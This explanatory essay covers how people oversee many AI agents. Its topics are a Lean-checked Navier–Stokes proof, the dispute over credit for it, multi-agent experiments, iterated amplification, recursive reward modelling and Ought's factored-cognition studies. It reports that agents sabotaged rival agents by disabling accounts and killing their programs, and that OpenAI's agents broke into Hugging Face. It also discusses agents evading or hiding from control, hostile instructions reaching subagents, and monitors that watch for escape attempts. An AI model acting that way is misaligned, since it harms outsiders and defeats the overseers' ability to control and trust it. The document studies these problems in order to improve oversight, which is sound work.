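The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In their example, a fluid at rest forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, while the total energy stays finite.

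### What the agents and the staff did

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can blow up.

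OpenAI also tried some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), can blow up with no outside force. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

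Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, quoted in TechSpot, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

The proof arrived on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Most of the 10,000 agents probably worked for much less time, because OpenAI concentrated its agents on Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result. If the Euler group was among the first to start, about 38 hours remained after that result. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into a form a computer could check. OpenAI told reporters that a similar run would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

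OpenAI hasn't said whether the agents had an orchestrator or started subagents, so they may not have formed a delegation tree. OpenAI staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and carried ideas from group to group, but they can't have read most of what the agents wrote. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. If these averaged 80 words, as in the five-agent example that Passi and Singh cite, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about seven years of full-time work to read them all.

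### What Lean checks

The checking program was Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Each step in a Lean proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow.

The kernel receives only the finished proof, so its result doesn't depend on how many agents wrote the proof or how many of their attempts failed. The time needed for checking increases with the length of the proof, not the number of agents. An agent that misled the others would have wasted their time, but it couldn't have made a false step valid.

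A proof also covers cases that tests can miss, such as the half cents in the billing migration. A proof that both programs produce the same invoice for every possible order would have to cover half cents, even if no old order included one.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, which it treats as potentially misleading. One check lists the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes anything it assumes without proving. The strictest check uses a tool called Comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement separately, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves that statement, so an agent can't pass by proving something easier. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public collection of its Lean files, includes instructions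 for using Comparator, so outsiders can repeat the check without trusting OpenAI or its agents.

Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, even under Comparator. OpenAI used a later version of Lean. A second, independently written checker makes such failures less likely, though a proof could in principle exploit faults in both. Still, when experts fix a fault in the kernel, every later check becomes more reliable, whereas reading one agent's transcript checks only that agent.

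### What people must still judge

Lean can't determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People still have to confirm that it does, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

An earlier formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem badly misstated it. In January 2026 Lean users examined that version in an online discussion, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026). Tomas Skrivan noticed that a "solution" could apply to an empty region of space, where every equation holds because there is no point at which it could fail. Mirek Olšák used flaws like this to write short Lean proofs that no solution stays smooth forever and also that no solution ever breaks down. The reasoning in both proofs was valid, but the statements they proved weren't about the real problem.

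OpenAI's theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth forever with bounded energy. A second version covers flows that repeat in space. OpenAI matches the two versions to statements C and D in the Clay Institute's official description of the problem. To confirm the match, a mathematician has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. Neither version covers a fluid with no outside force, so someone who hears only that "the equations blow up" could think the agents proved more than they did.

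A verified proof may also be very hard to understand. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using AI models on related problems, and by 22 August they had a proof about the Euler equations that Lean had verified. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had planned to spend more time on a readable version, but released their work early, on 7 September, after word of it reached OpenAI.

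### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown the same for a less well-behaved force. Buckmaster says almost nobody else he knew of was taking this route, so he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof also involved a force. He had put drafts of the work into Codex. According to Live Science, he asked OpenAI twice whether it had trained the model on those sessions, and got no answer about training. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

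OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before it was released, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It acknowledges that its effort began with a rumour, which it later realised was about the pair. At first, it also wrote that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it said this was unlikely.

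The next day OpenAI went further, calling it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough on 15 August, but not earlier drafts from a project that had lasted most of a year.

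Lean can't settle this dispute, because its kernel would accept the same proof whether the agents had worked out the method themselves, read it in a published paper or learned it from someone's private drafts.

The similarity of the methods doesn't settle the question either. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. The agents could have found those papers in their copy of the internet, and OpenAI had assigned groups to every official version of the problem, including the two that allow a force. This offers an innocent explanation for the resemblance but doesn't rule out other influences.

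Records of the run could help narrow down where the method came from. The dated prompts, including those that Codex compiled from the groups' ideas, would show whether staff had suggested it. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. The agents' messages and web lookups would show when the method first appeared and what the agents had read just before. An investigator could find that point by searching the 2.7 million messages rather than reading them all.

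But even a complete record of the run might not show that a model had learned an idea from someone's drafts during training, because the model could produce the idea with no visible source. An investigator would need to know which data went into each version of the model, including the one OpenAI introduced partway through. The investigator would also need the terms of Buckmaster's Codex account, which may determine whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts.

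Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began. He also alleges that at a meeting on 6 September, Sébastien Bubeck, the head of OpenAI's mathematics research, pushed to exclude Alpöge from authorship. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". The agents' records would not help establish what happened at the meeting. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) observes that the dispute raises the question of whether other scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

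### Games and software flaws

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared store of code. Some groups had to organise themselves, others received a list of teams to form, and others had a chief executive agent that assigned the work.

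The games were bad under all three arrangements. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic concluded that the models had poor taste in games and needed a lot of human direction.

Anthropic could automatically measure how well the agents combined their code. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and those running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them. Newer models merged most of theirs, but the games were still poor. An overseer who watched only the share of merged changes would have seen great progress from one generation of models to the next and missed that nobody would want to play the games.

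Anthropic reports no automatic test of whether a game was good, so the agents had no sign of failure equivalent to a rejected proof. We can't tell how much such a test would have helped, because OpenAI's run also had a stronger model, far more agents and staff who redirected the work.

Anthropic had better results when it asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

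The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw found and the independent agents about 310,000. The comparison is skewed in the group's favour because the independent agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods roughly equal in tokens per flaw.

The arbiter is a weaker check than Lean because it is an agent and can make mistakes. Anthropic doesn't give the arbiter's error rate. If the arbiter ran on the same model as the agents, it might accept the errors they tend to make. Its workload grows with the number of reports, so a larger group of agents would need more arbiters or a faster one.

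An arbiter also can't reveal what the agents failed to find. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, even though its list was much longer. A list of confirmed flaws, however carefully checked, can't tell a developer that a program is safe.

### When checking the result is enough

An overseer can rely on an outcome check alone if it covers everything they want from the result and they don't mind how the agents got there. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem, Lean meets the first condition for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to know who deserves the credit. When a larger job has no such check, developers can try to split it into parts that each have one.

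The second condition fails if the agents can do damage along the way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents running the same model each had to port one Python program to a different language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. A test of the winner's finished program might have found nothing wrong.

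An overseer who saw only the end of a run could also be misled about how the three agents had treated each other. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but in some of them one agent had first won by force.

Agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's first internal alert came six days after the attack's peak, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

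OpenAI says that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout the Navier–Stokes run, so it didn't rely on Lean alone. Isolation makes monitoring easier, because an automated monitor can ignore the mathematics and look for attempts to get out. The developer in the billing migration could similarly give the agents a database of invented customers and no access to the live one. The developer could still compare the invoices at the end.

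## Iterated amplification: building the overseer out of the agents

Lean could check the Navier–Stokes proof because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly. Nobody can write such a check for whether a transport plan is good or a computer network is secure, and the work may be too large for one person to judge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a method called iterated amplification, in which people judge such work with help from copies of the model they are training. The copies give better help as the model improves, so the overseer's ability grows along with the agent's.

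*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the problem as a missing training signal. To train a model, developers need some way to tell good work from bad. A program can do this for the game of Go, and people can do it for image labels. Where neither can, developers tend to train on a substitute that is easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. A model that gets very good at raising reported satisfaction may do so by manipulating the users. Waiting for real outcomes is safer but slow, since a city may need ten years to find out whether its new transit system works.

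### The training loop

The method needs a person and a model, X. It repeats these steps:

1. Give the person a question.
2. Let the person put subquestions to copies of X, reading each answer before choosing the next subquestion.
3. Have the person combine the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Train X to give that answer when it receives the original question alone.
5. Start again with the improved X.

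Steps 2 and 3 are the amplification, because the person and several copies of X can together answer questions that one copy can't. Researchers call step 4 distillation, since it packs the work of a slow group into one fast model. At the start X answers at random, so it doesn't help the person, and it learns to answer only questions the person can answer unaided. Once X can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones.

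A person could not answer enough questions to train a large model this way. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers. That model generates the training examples. The person must keep supplying new examples as X improves, because better answers call for different follow-up questions.

X has no outside score that defines a good answer. If the question is which of two transit designs is better, copies of X can estimate the costs, passenger numbers and risks, but the person decides how much a shorter journey is worth. X is supposed to learn such value judgements along with the facts. Recursive Agent Optimization, by contrast, starts from a check on the final answer.

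### One question through two rounds

Suppose the developer in the billing migration wants to know whether the new program is ready to replace the old one. X can already answer short questions about a few lines of code, the kind a person could answer without help.

| Round | Question for the person | What copies of X answer | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the new code always charge the same tax? | The old code rounds an exact half to the even number. The new code rounds it up. A 5% tax on 50 cents is 2.5 cents. | No. The old program charges 2 cents and the new one 3. |
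| 2 | Is the new program ready? | The tax code doesn't match the old one. The discount code does. The logs show no access to the live customer database. | No. Fix the rounding first. |

Between rounds, X trains on the first answer and many others like it until it can answer questions about the whole tax code directly. In round 2, the person doesn't need to know that rounding might be a problem, because the improved X reports the mismatch in one step.

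If training loses nothing, the original X stands in for one person. After round 1 it stands in for a person with three helpers, or 4 people, and after round 2 for a person with three such groups, or 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. With k subquestions per question and n rounds, the number is

1 + k + k² + ... + k^n

Each round still involves only one person and k copies of the model. With ten subquestions, nine rounds would produce a model that stands in for about 1.1 billion people.

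### HCH, a tree of people consulting copies of themselves

Christiano described the ideal version of this tree in a 2016 post, republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the acronym is recursive, like the tree.

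HCH defines what the trained model's answers should approximate, though nobody can build the tree itself. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but added that it had plenty of problems.

Readers of the post immediately raised one of these problems. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, the copies do the same and nobody does any work. A commenter replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the others into smaller ones, so that every branch eventually reaches a question somebody can answer. Another said the definition may allow strange solutions, such as an answer that persuades everyone who reads it to repeat it. Christiano agreed that the definition allows several solutions unless the questions get simpler, and that researchers would have to rule out the bad ones.

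The capability of such a tree is hard to guess. Christiano was asked about one with ten levels of people, each of whom has one day and can pass down ten questions. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. He thought the tree's ability was roughly in the range of starting without calculus and arriving at general relativity, provided people could also pass along references to material they hadn't read. The questioner doubted this because nobody can become fluent in calculus in one day. Christiano acknowledged that most people were less optimistic than he was.

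### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five artificial problems. They replaced the person with a program that split every question by a fixed rule.

| Problem | Typical question | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where is an item after k identical shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
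| Connected groups | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point to another? | 24,000 |
| Pattern search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

To find where an item is after 13 shuffles, the program queries X for the item's position after 6, queries X again for where an item in that position would be after 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. X has to build on its own earlier answers about fewer shuffles, because it never receives a correct answer to the original question from outside.

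X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the splitting program had to demonstrate only tens of thousands of splits. If this ratio holds for real work, people could teach a model to divide problems with far fewer examples than they would need to teach it the solutions.

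The experiments also give some evidence of how errors spread. On the shuffling task, the person-plus-copies system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one. In the shortest-path task, the splitting program checked the answers it received. If X named a point as the next step on the route, the program looked up whether that point was adjacent to the starting point. It also compared alternative suggestions and marked an answer as unknown when the parts were inconsistent. These checks may have kept errors from spreading, but they depended on the program being able to look up true facts about the network whenever it needed them.

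The study contains no human judgement. Christiano and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate how they do it. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

### What the argument needs

The case for the method works by induction. If people can trust the model in one round, and each round preserves that trust, they can trust the final model however capable it has become. The argument depends on several conditions holding in every round.

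Iterated amplification works only if splitting a question improves the answer. According to Christiano and colleagues, the improvement can be small. X can learn from ten copies coordinated by a person even if they do only 10% better than one copy. The copies can work one after another if the task doesn't allow parallel work, and they are easier to manage than people because they have no careers or rivalries. But on the PlanCraft benchmark, every team that Kim and colleagues tested did worse than a single agent, and a model trained to imitate such a team would get worse with each round. The training questions must also include every kind of subquestion that arises along the way, or X will have to answer some it isn't prepared for.

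Each combination of steps has to be as safe as the steps themselves, which is hard to ensure. Christiano's example is a person who asks one copy of the agent what the user wants and another which action would best achieve it. Each question is reasonable, but together they produce an action chosen to fit a description of the user's wishes as closely as possible, including any mistakes in the description. He concluded that good sense would not be enough to prevent this. The person would also need to understand which kinds of search for the "best" action are dangerous, and researchers had not yet worked that out.

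Training must then preserve whatever made the group trustworthy. A model can match the group's answers on nearly every training question and still behave differently on a rare one. It may also reach its answers differently, since it doesn't have to split questions internally as the person did. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also inspect the model at intervals during training. This adds process monitoring to a method that otherwise evaluates only answers.

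Finally, the system must correct errors faster than it accumulates them.

### Correcting errors by vote

Suppose each copy of X gives a bad answer with probability p, a person relies on ten copies, and one bad answer spoils the result. The chance of a bad result is then 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is 9.6% for p = 1%. If the next model imitates the person working with these ten copies, and a person then relies on ten copies of that model, the chance rises to 63%.

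Christiano's name for the remedy is reliability amplification. In the simplest form, three copies answer every subquestion and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which happens with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%. Ten subquestions decided this way give a 0.3% chance of a bad result, so the error rate falls from 1% to 0.3% even though the question has become harder. The table continues the calculation for three rounds, assuming that the person who combines the answers makes no mistakes.

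| Starting error rate | Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No vote | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | Majority of three | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | Majority of three | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |

With ten subquestions, each round makes the system more reliable if the error rate is below about 3.5% and less reliable if it is above that turning point. The rough estimate by He that 6% of handoffs in existing multi-agent systems go off target would be above it. With only three subquestions, the turning point is about 13%, so a narrower tree tolerates much worse components.

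These figures assume the copies err independently, and copies of one model often don't. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from questions that mislead every copy. Voting can't remove that half, and over ten subquestions it leaves a 4.9% chance of a bad result, almost five times the starting rate. The loop then fails even though each copy looks reliable when tested alone.

Christiano's actual proposal was more elaborate, because an open question has many acceptable answers and three good copies may give three different ones. The copies would discuss the question, each propose an action, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The system would then choose at random among the proposals with the most votes. This works only if good copies can recognise one another's good proposals, and if no bad copy is so much cleverer than the others that it can persuade them. The discussion also takes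 time away from working on the question, so the system loses some ability in order to be more reliable. Christiano hoped that each round of splitting would add more ability than the voting took away, which he thought plausible but far from certain.

### How much each person should see

Some questions will mislead every copy in the same way. A clever argument hidden in a document could persuade one copy to work against the user, and would persuade the other two as well. Christiano proposed restricting what each member of the tree can read, so that no member receives a message complicated enough to contain such an argument.

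The researcher William Saunders pointed out that this leads to two very different pictures of the overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer gets a long document and between 15 minutes and a day to work on it. A low-bandwidth overseer receives only messages from a limited set and passes the rest of the material along without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a careful person would be safe with a set of 100 million messages and unsafe with a set of 10^30. Saunders calculated that this range corresponds to messages of about 10 to 38 words in ordinary English.

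If the set of possible messages were small enough, ten testers could make real progress searching it for dangerous ones before anyone relied on the system. Christiano estimated that they could try about two million messages in a year, and that focusing on where dangerous messages were likely to be would make the search 10 to 1,000 times more effective.

But the restriction limits what the system can do. Someone who translates a sentence relies on a sense of the whole that they can't reduce to rules. If no member of the tree may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after many rounds the system might be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. A person who sees ten words at a time would also struggle to notice that a task message was missing the rule about matching invoices to the cent.

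Christiano's confidence was mainly in the low-bandwidth version of the proposal. Saunders warned that someone who imagines the high-bandwidth version, in which sensible people read documents and talk to assistants, may find it plausible and mistakenly count Christiano's optimism as further support. Saunders also observed that a table listing the person's reply to every permitted message could replace the person in the low-bandwidth version, so anyone who expects that version to work has to believe that a huge number of such tables could work too.

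Today's subagents are close to the high-bandwidth version because, even if their task messages are short, they can open any file they have access to, including one that contains hostile instructions. Claude Code's classifier checks for the effects of such instructions when a subagent finishes, which can catch an attack but doesn't prevent the instructions from reaching the subagent.

### Recursive reward modelling

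In iterated amplification, the person and the copies answer the question themselves. They could instead judge another agent's answer, which is often easier. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) builds on this difference.

In reward modelling, a person rates an agent's results, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to earn high ones. This fails when the person can't tell whether a result is good. Leike and colleagues propose first training an agent to help people evaluate a harder task, which is help that people can rate themselves. The person then uses that help to rate a second agent on the harder task, and the second agent can later help rate a third.

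Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rating each draft would mean reading a whole book. An assistant could instead summarise the plot, follow how each character develops and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and a person can rate how well the assistant did it.

An analogy from mathematics shows why this might reach beyond what a person can judge alone. It is hard to find a route through a large network that visits every point exactly once, but easy to check a route that someone proposes. Ordinary reward modelling covers problems of this kind, in which the agent looks for an x that passes the person's test:

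there is an x such that φ(x)

With one assistant, the person can take on problems of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)

For example, x could be a plan and y an objection to it. The agent proposes a plan and the assistant looks for the strongest objection, so the person judges only that pair and doesn't have to think of every possible objection. Each further assistant adds another "there is" or "for every". The comparison holds only to the extent that the assistant finds the strongest objection.

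The evaluation also has to cover every aspect of the result that matters. If the person and the assistants neglect one, the new agent may do anything with it, however carefully they rate the rest. This is how the rounding error got past the translator's success criteria in the SERA example. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a way to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects that the division leaves out.

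Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses ratings instead of imitation. Ratings make it easier for an agent to outperform its teachers, but also give it a reason to look for results that only seem good to them. They leave open whether a weaker agent's mistakes would grow as it helps to train a stronger one, or whether training could dampen them. They also expect the person's share of the work to shrink with every round, as assistants fill in more of the detail. The person would then judge mostly from other agents' reports, as a developer at the top of a delegation tree does now. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar unsettled question about splitting tasks in general: how to make sure that the divided task still serves the purpose of the oversight.

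### The same shape with a different purpose

In both iterated amplification and Claude Code, one party splits a job, copies of a model do the parts, and somebody combines the results. Christiano proposed this structure as a way to supply oversight, whereas products like Claude Code use it to get work done.

| | Iterated amplification | Today's delegation trees |
|---|---|---|
| What the tree produces | Judgements that train the next model | Finished work |
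| Who splits and combines | A person, or a model trained to predict that person | An orchestrator, by its own judgement |
| What the parts are | Questions | Tasks, often with tools that change files |
| Layers running at once | One | Up to three by default in Claude Code, five in OpenClaw |
| What remains afterwards | A model that answers in one step | The work, and transcripts for as long as the product keeps them |
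| Where an uncorrected error goes | Into the next model's training | Into the result |

The second row matters most for the person at the top. In the proposal, every split imitates a choice that a person made or would have made. In the billing migration, nobody showed the translator how to divide the invoice code or what to report back. Products have adopted the part of the design that adds ability, but not the part meant to keep the tree's judgement close to a person's.

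The products do better at keeping records. Training discards the tree, so someone who uses the finished model gets a single answer with no transcripts behind it. If the model learned in an early round to overlook rounding errors, the user has no record of the subanswers where the habit began. A developer who suspects that Claude Code has overlooked a rounding error can at least open the tax subagent's transcript.

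Developers could add some of the missing part to a delegation tree without new training. After the agents finish the migration, the developer could start a second set of subagents only to answer questions about the work. The developer would choose the questions, split those that were too large, and draw a conclusion from the answers. This would take more of the developer's time than reading the root agent's summary. The developer could also miss errors that both sets of agents share, since they probably run on the same model.

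### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, gave the fullest early criticism in 2018, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky doubted that a tree of limited people could understand things that no member understood. He imagined people who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then have to stop, and he asked whether any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that has no everyday analogy. He thought they could do so only by blindly following the steps of some larger program, like a person who produces Chinese sentences from rules without knowing the language.

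In that case, he argued, the people's good intentions would not protect anyone, because people can refuse to take part in something harmful only if they can see the harm. Christiano agreed that a group doesn't automatically inherit the good intentions of its members. But he replied that harmful goals result from particular kinds of optimisation, and that he wanted to increase the group's ability without introducing those. He thought experiments could settle whether people can divide hard thinking into small pieces.

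Yudkowsky asked whether a group can get far beyond what its members can follow. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run doesn't settle this, because each agent already had extensive knowledge of advanced mathematics.

Yudkowsky also objected that the method depends on how closely the model imitates people. If a developer asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it is easy to test that the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending out radio signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would not add anything like that, but a model that merely produces programs people can't tell from the programmer's might. He thought that a perfect imitation would already require a dangerously powerful AI.

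Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was unrealistic and relied instead on two lines of research. One would let a stronger overseer see enough of a weaker model's reasoning to notice hidden side effects, and the other would find the rare situations in which a model behaves badly. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. The concession is substantial because the training loop can't provide trustworthy oversight without methods that did not exist when he proposed it.

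The broader disagreement continued at a conference in August 2026, where Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not make superintelligent AI safe. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote a related 2018 proposal in which AI systems debate each other before a human judge, signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of the event.

Christiano has become more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. One reason he gave was that alignment remains difficult. He also noted that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead agents to undermine human control and hide that they had done so. The 2018 experiments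 used imitation, with no reward to maximise. The statement doesn't mention amplification.

Two months later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves while AI is advancing very quickly. People would then have to judge a solution they might not have been able to find, which is the problem amplification was meant to solve. It could help only if people can split such judgements into parts. Researchers have tested this directly, with human volunteers in place of the copies.

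## Experiments on splitting work and judgement into small parts

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed it to someone who hadn't seen it before. The relay tested factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small parts that others can do without knowing the rest. Iterated amplification depends on this idea. Ben Goldhaber led the relay with input from Ought, a nonprofit research organisation that mainly ran such experiments. Its donors included Paul Christiano.

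### Ten minutes per programmer

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need some mathematics and a short program. One programmer working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes on each. The relay players communicated only through a shared notes document and a shared code editor, and the website checked their final answers.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would have been enough for one person to finish many of them. But the work was spread unevenly, and 15 of the problems had chains of five players or fewer, so many attempts stopped before they had a fair chance of success.

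The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never found the bug, a line of code that set the first digit of a number wrongly. Nobody could both understand the program and locate the fault in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that counted as wrong because it was off by one hundred-millionth.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. The same player made good progress when the notes asked for something self-contained, such as a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to label their notes so that the next person would know what to skip, and others spent their turns tidying up.

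Goldhaber and his colleagues concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. They hadn't run a controlled comparison and couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software made the relay less efficient. The relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could read the whole problem.

Ought's own software was stricter. It arranged questions in a tree and showed each participant only one of them. Each question came with a time budget, part of which the participant could pass on to subquestions, and a limit on how many characters could go in or out (Ought, 2018).

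### From splitting the work to splitting the judgement

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking people to divide a task to asking them to divide the evaluation of an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, two of which also apply to recursive reward modelling: checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and the model in training doesn't have to imitate people perfectly. Ought had also found that dividing any interesting task required an extremely large tree of work.

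In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge with a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new contest in which a different judge chose between the experts' two replies. Neither expert could misquote the review, so the judges could rely on quotations.

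These trees became too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. It had also expected players to discover good strategies through competition, but they mostly found ways to exploit the rules. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown the method to work reliably.

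### Judging an argument one step at a time

The next experiment, by Ought (2020), was simpler and produced quantitative results. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about each, either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations meant to rebut it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges assessed each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

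The table shows the results for claims alone, for one-layer arguments (quotations that directly support the claim) and for two-layer arguments (subclaims, each with its own quotations).

| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| One layer of argument | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Two layers of argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

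Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the arguments helped only a little. The figures also overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the passing thresholds after seeing the data, separately for each row, to let few false claims through. With two layers, a step passed if every judge gave it at least about a 23% chance of holding. Under a more ordinary rule, which required three-quarters of the judges to put each step above 50%, the share of correct verdicts fell to 59%, and four in ten of the accepted claims were false.

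The results depended so much on the passing mark because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims an average probability above 50%.

Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under the ordinary rule. In eight of them, judges didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing. For example, one argument said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. The rules allowed the rebutting expert to use only quotations, so the expert couldn't point out that evidence was missing.

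In another case, the short quotations were misleading. A review called some activists "kids" and "brats", so judges believed the activists were in high school. Details elsewhere in the review showed that they were older, but no single short passage did.

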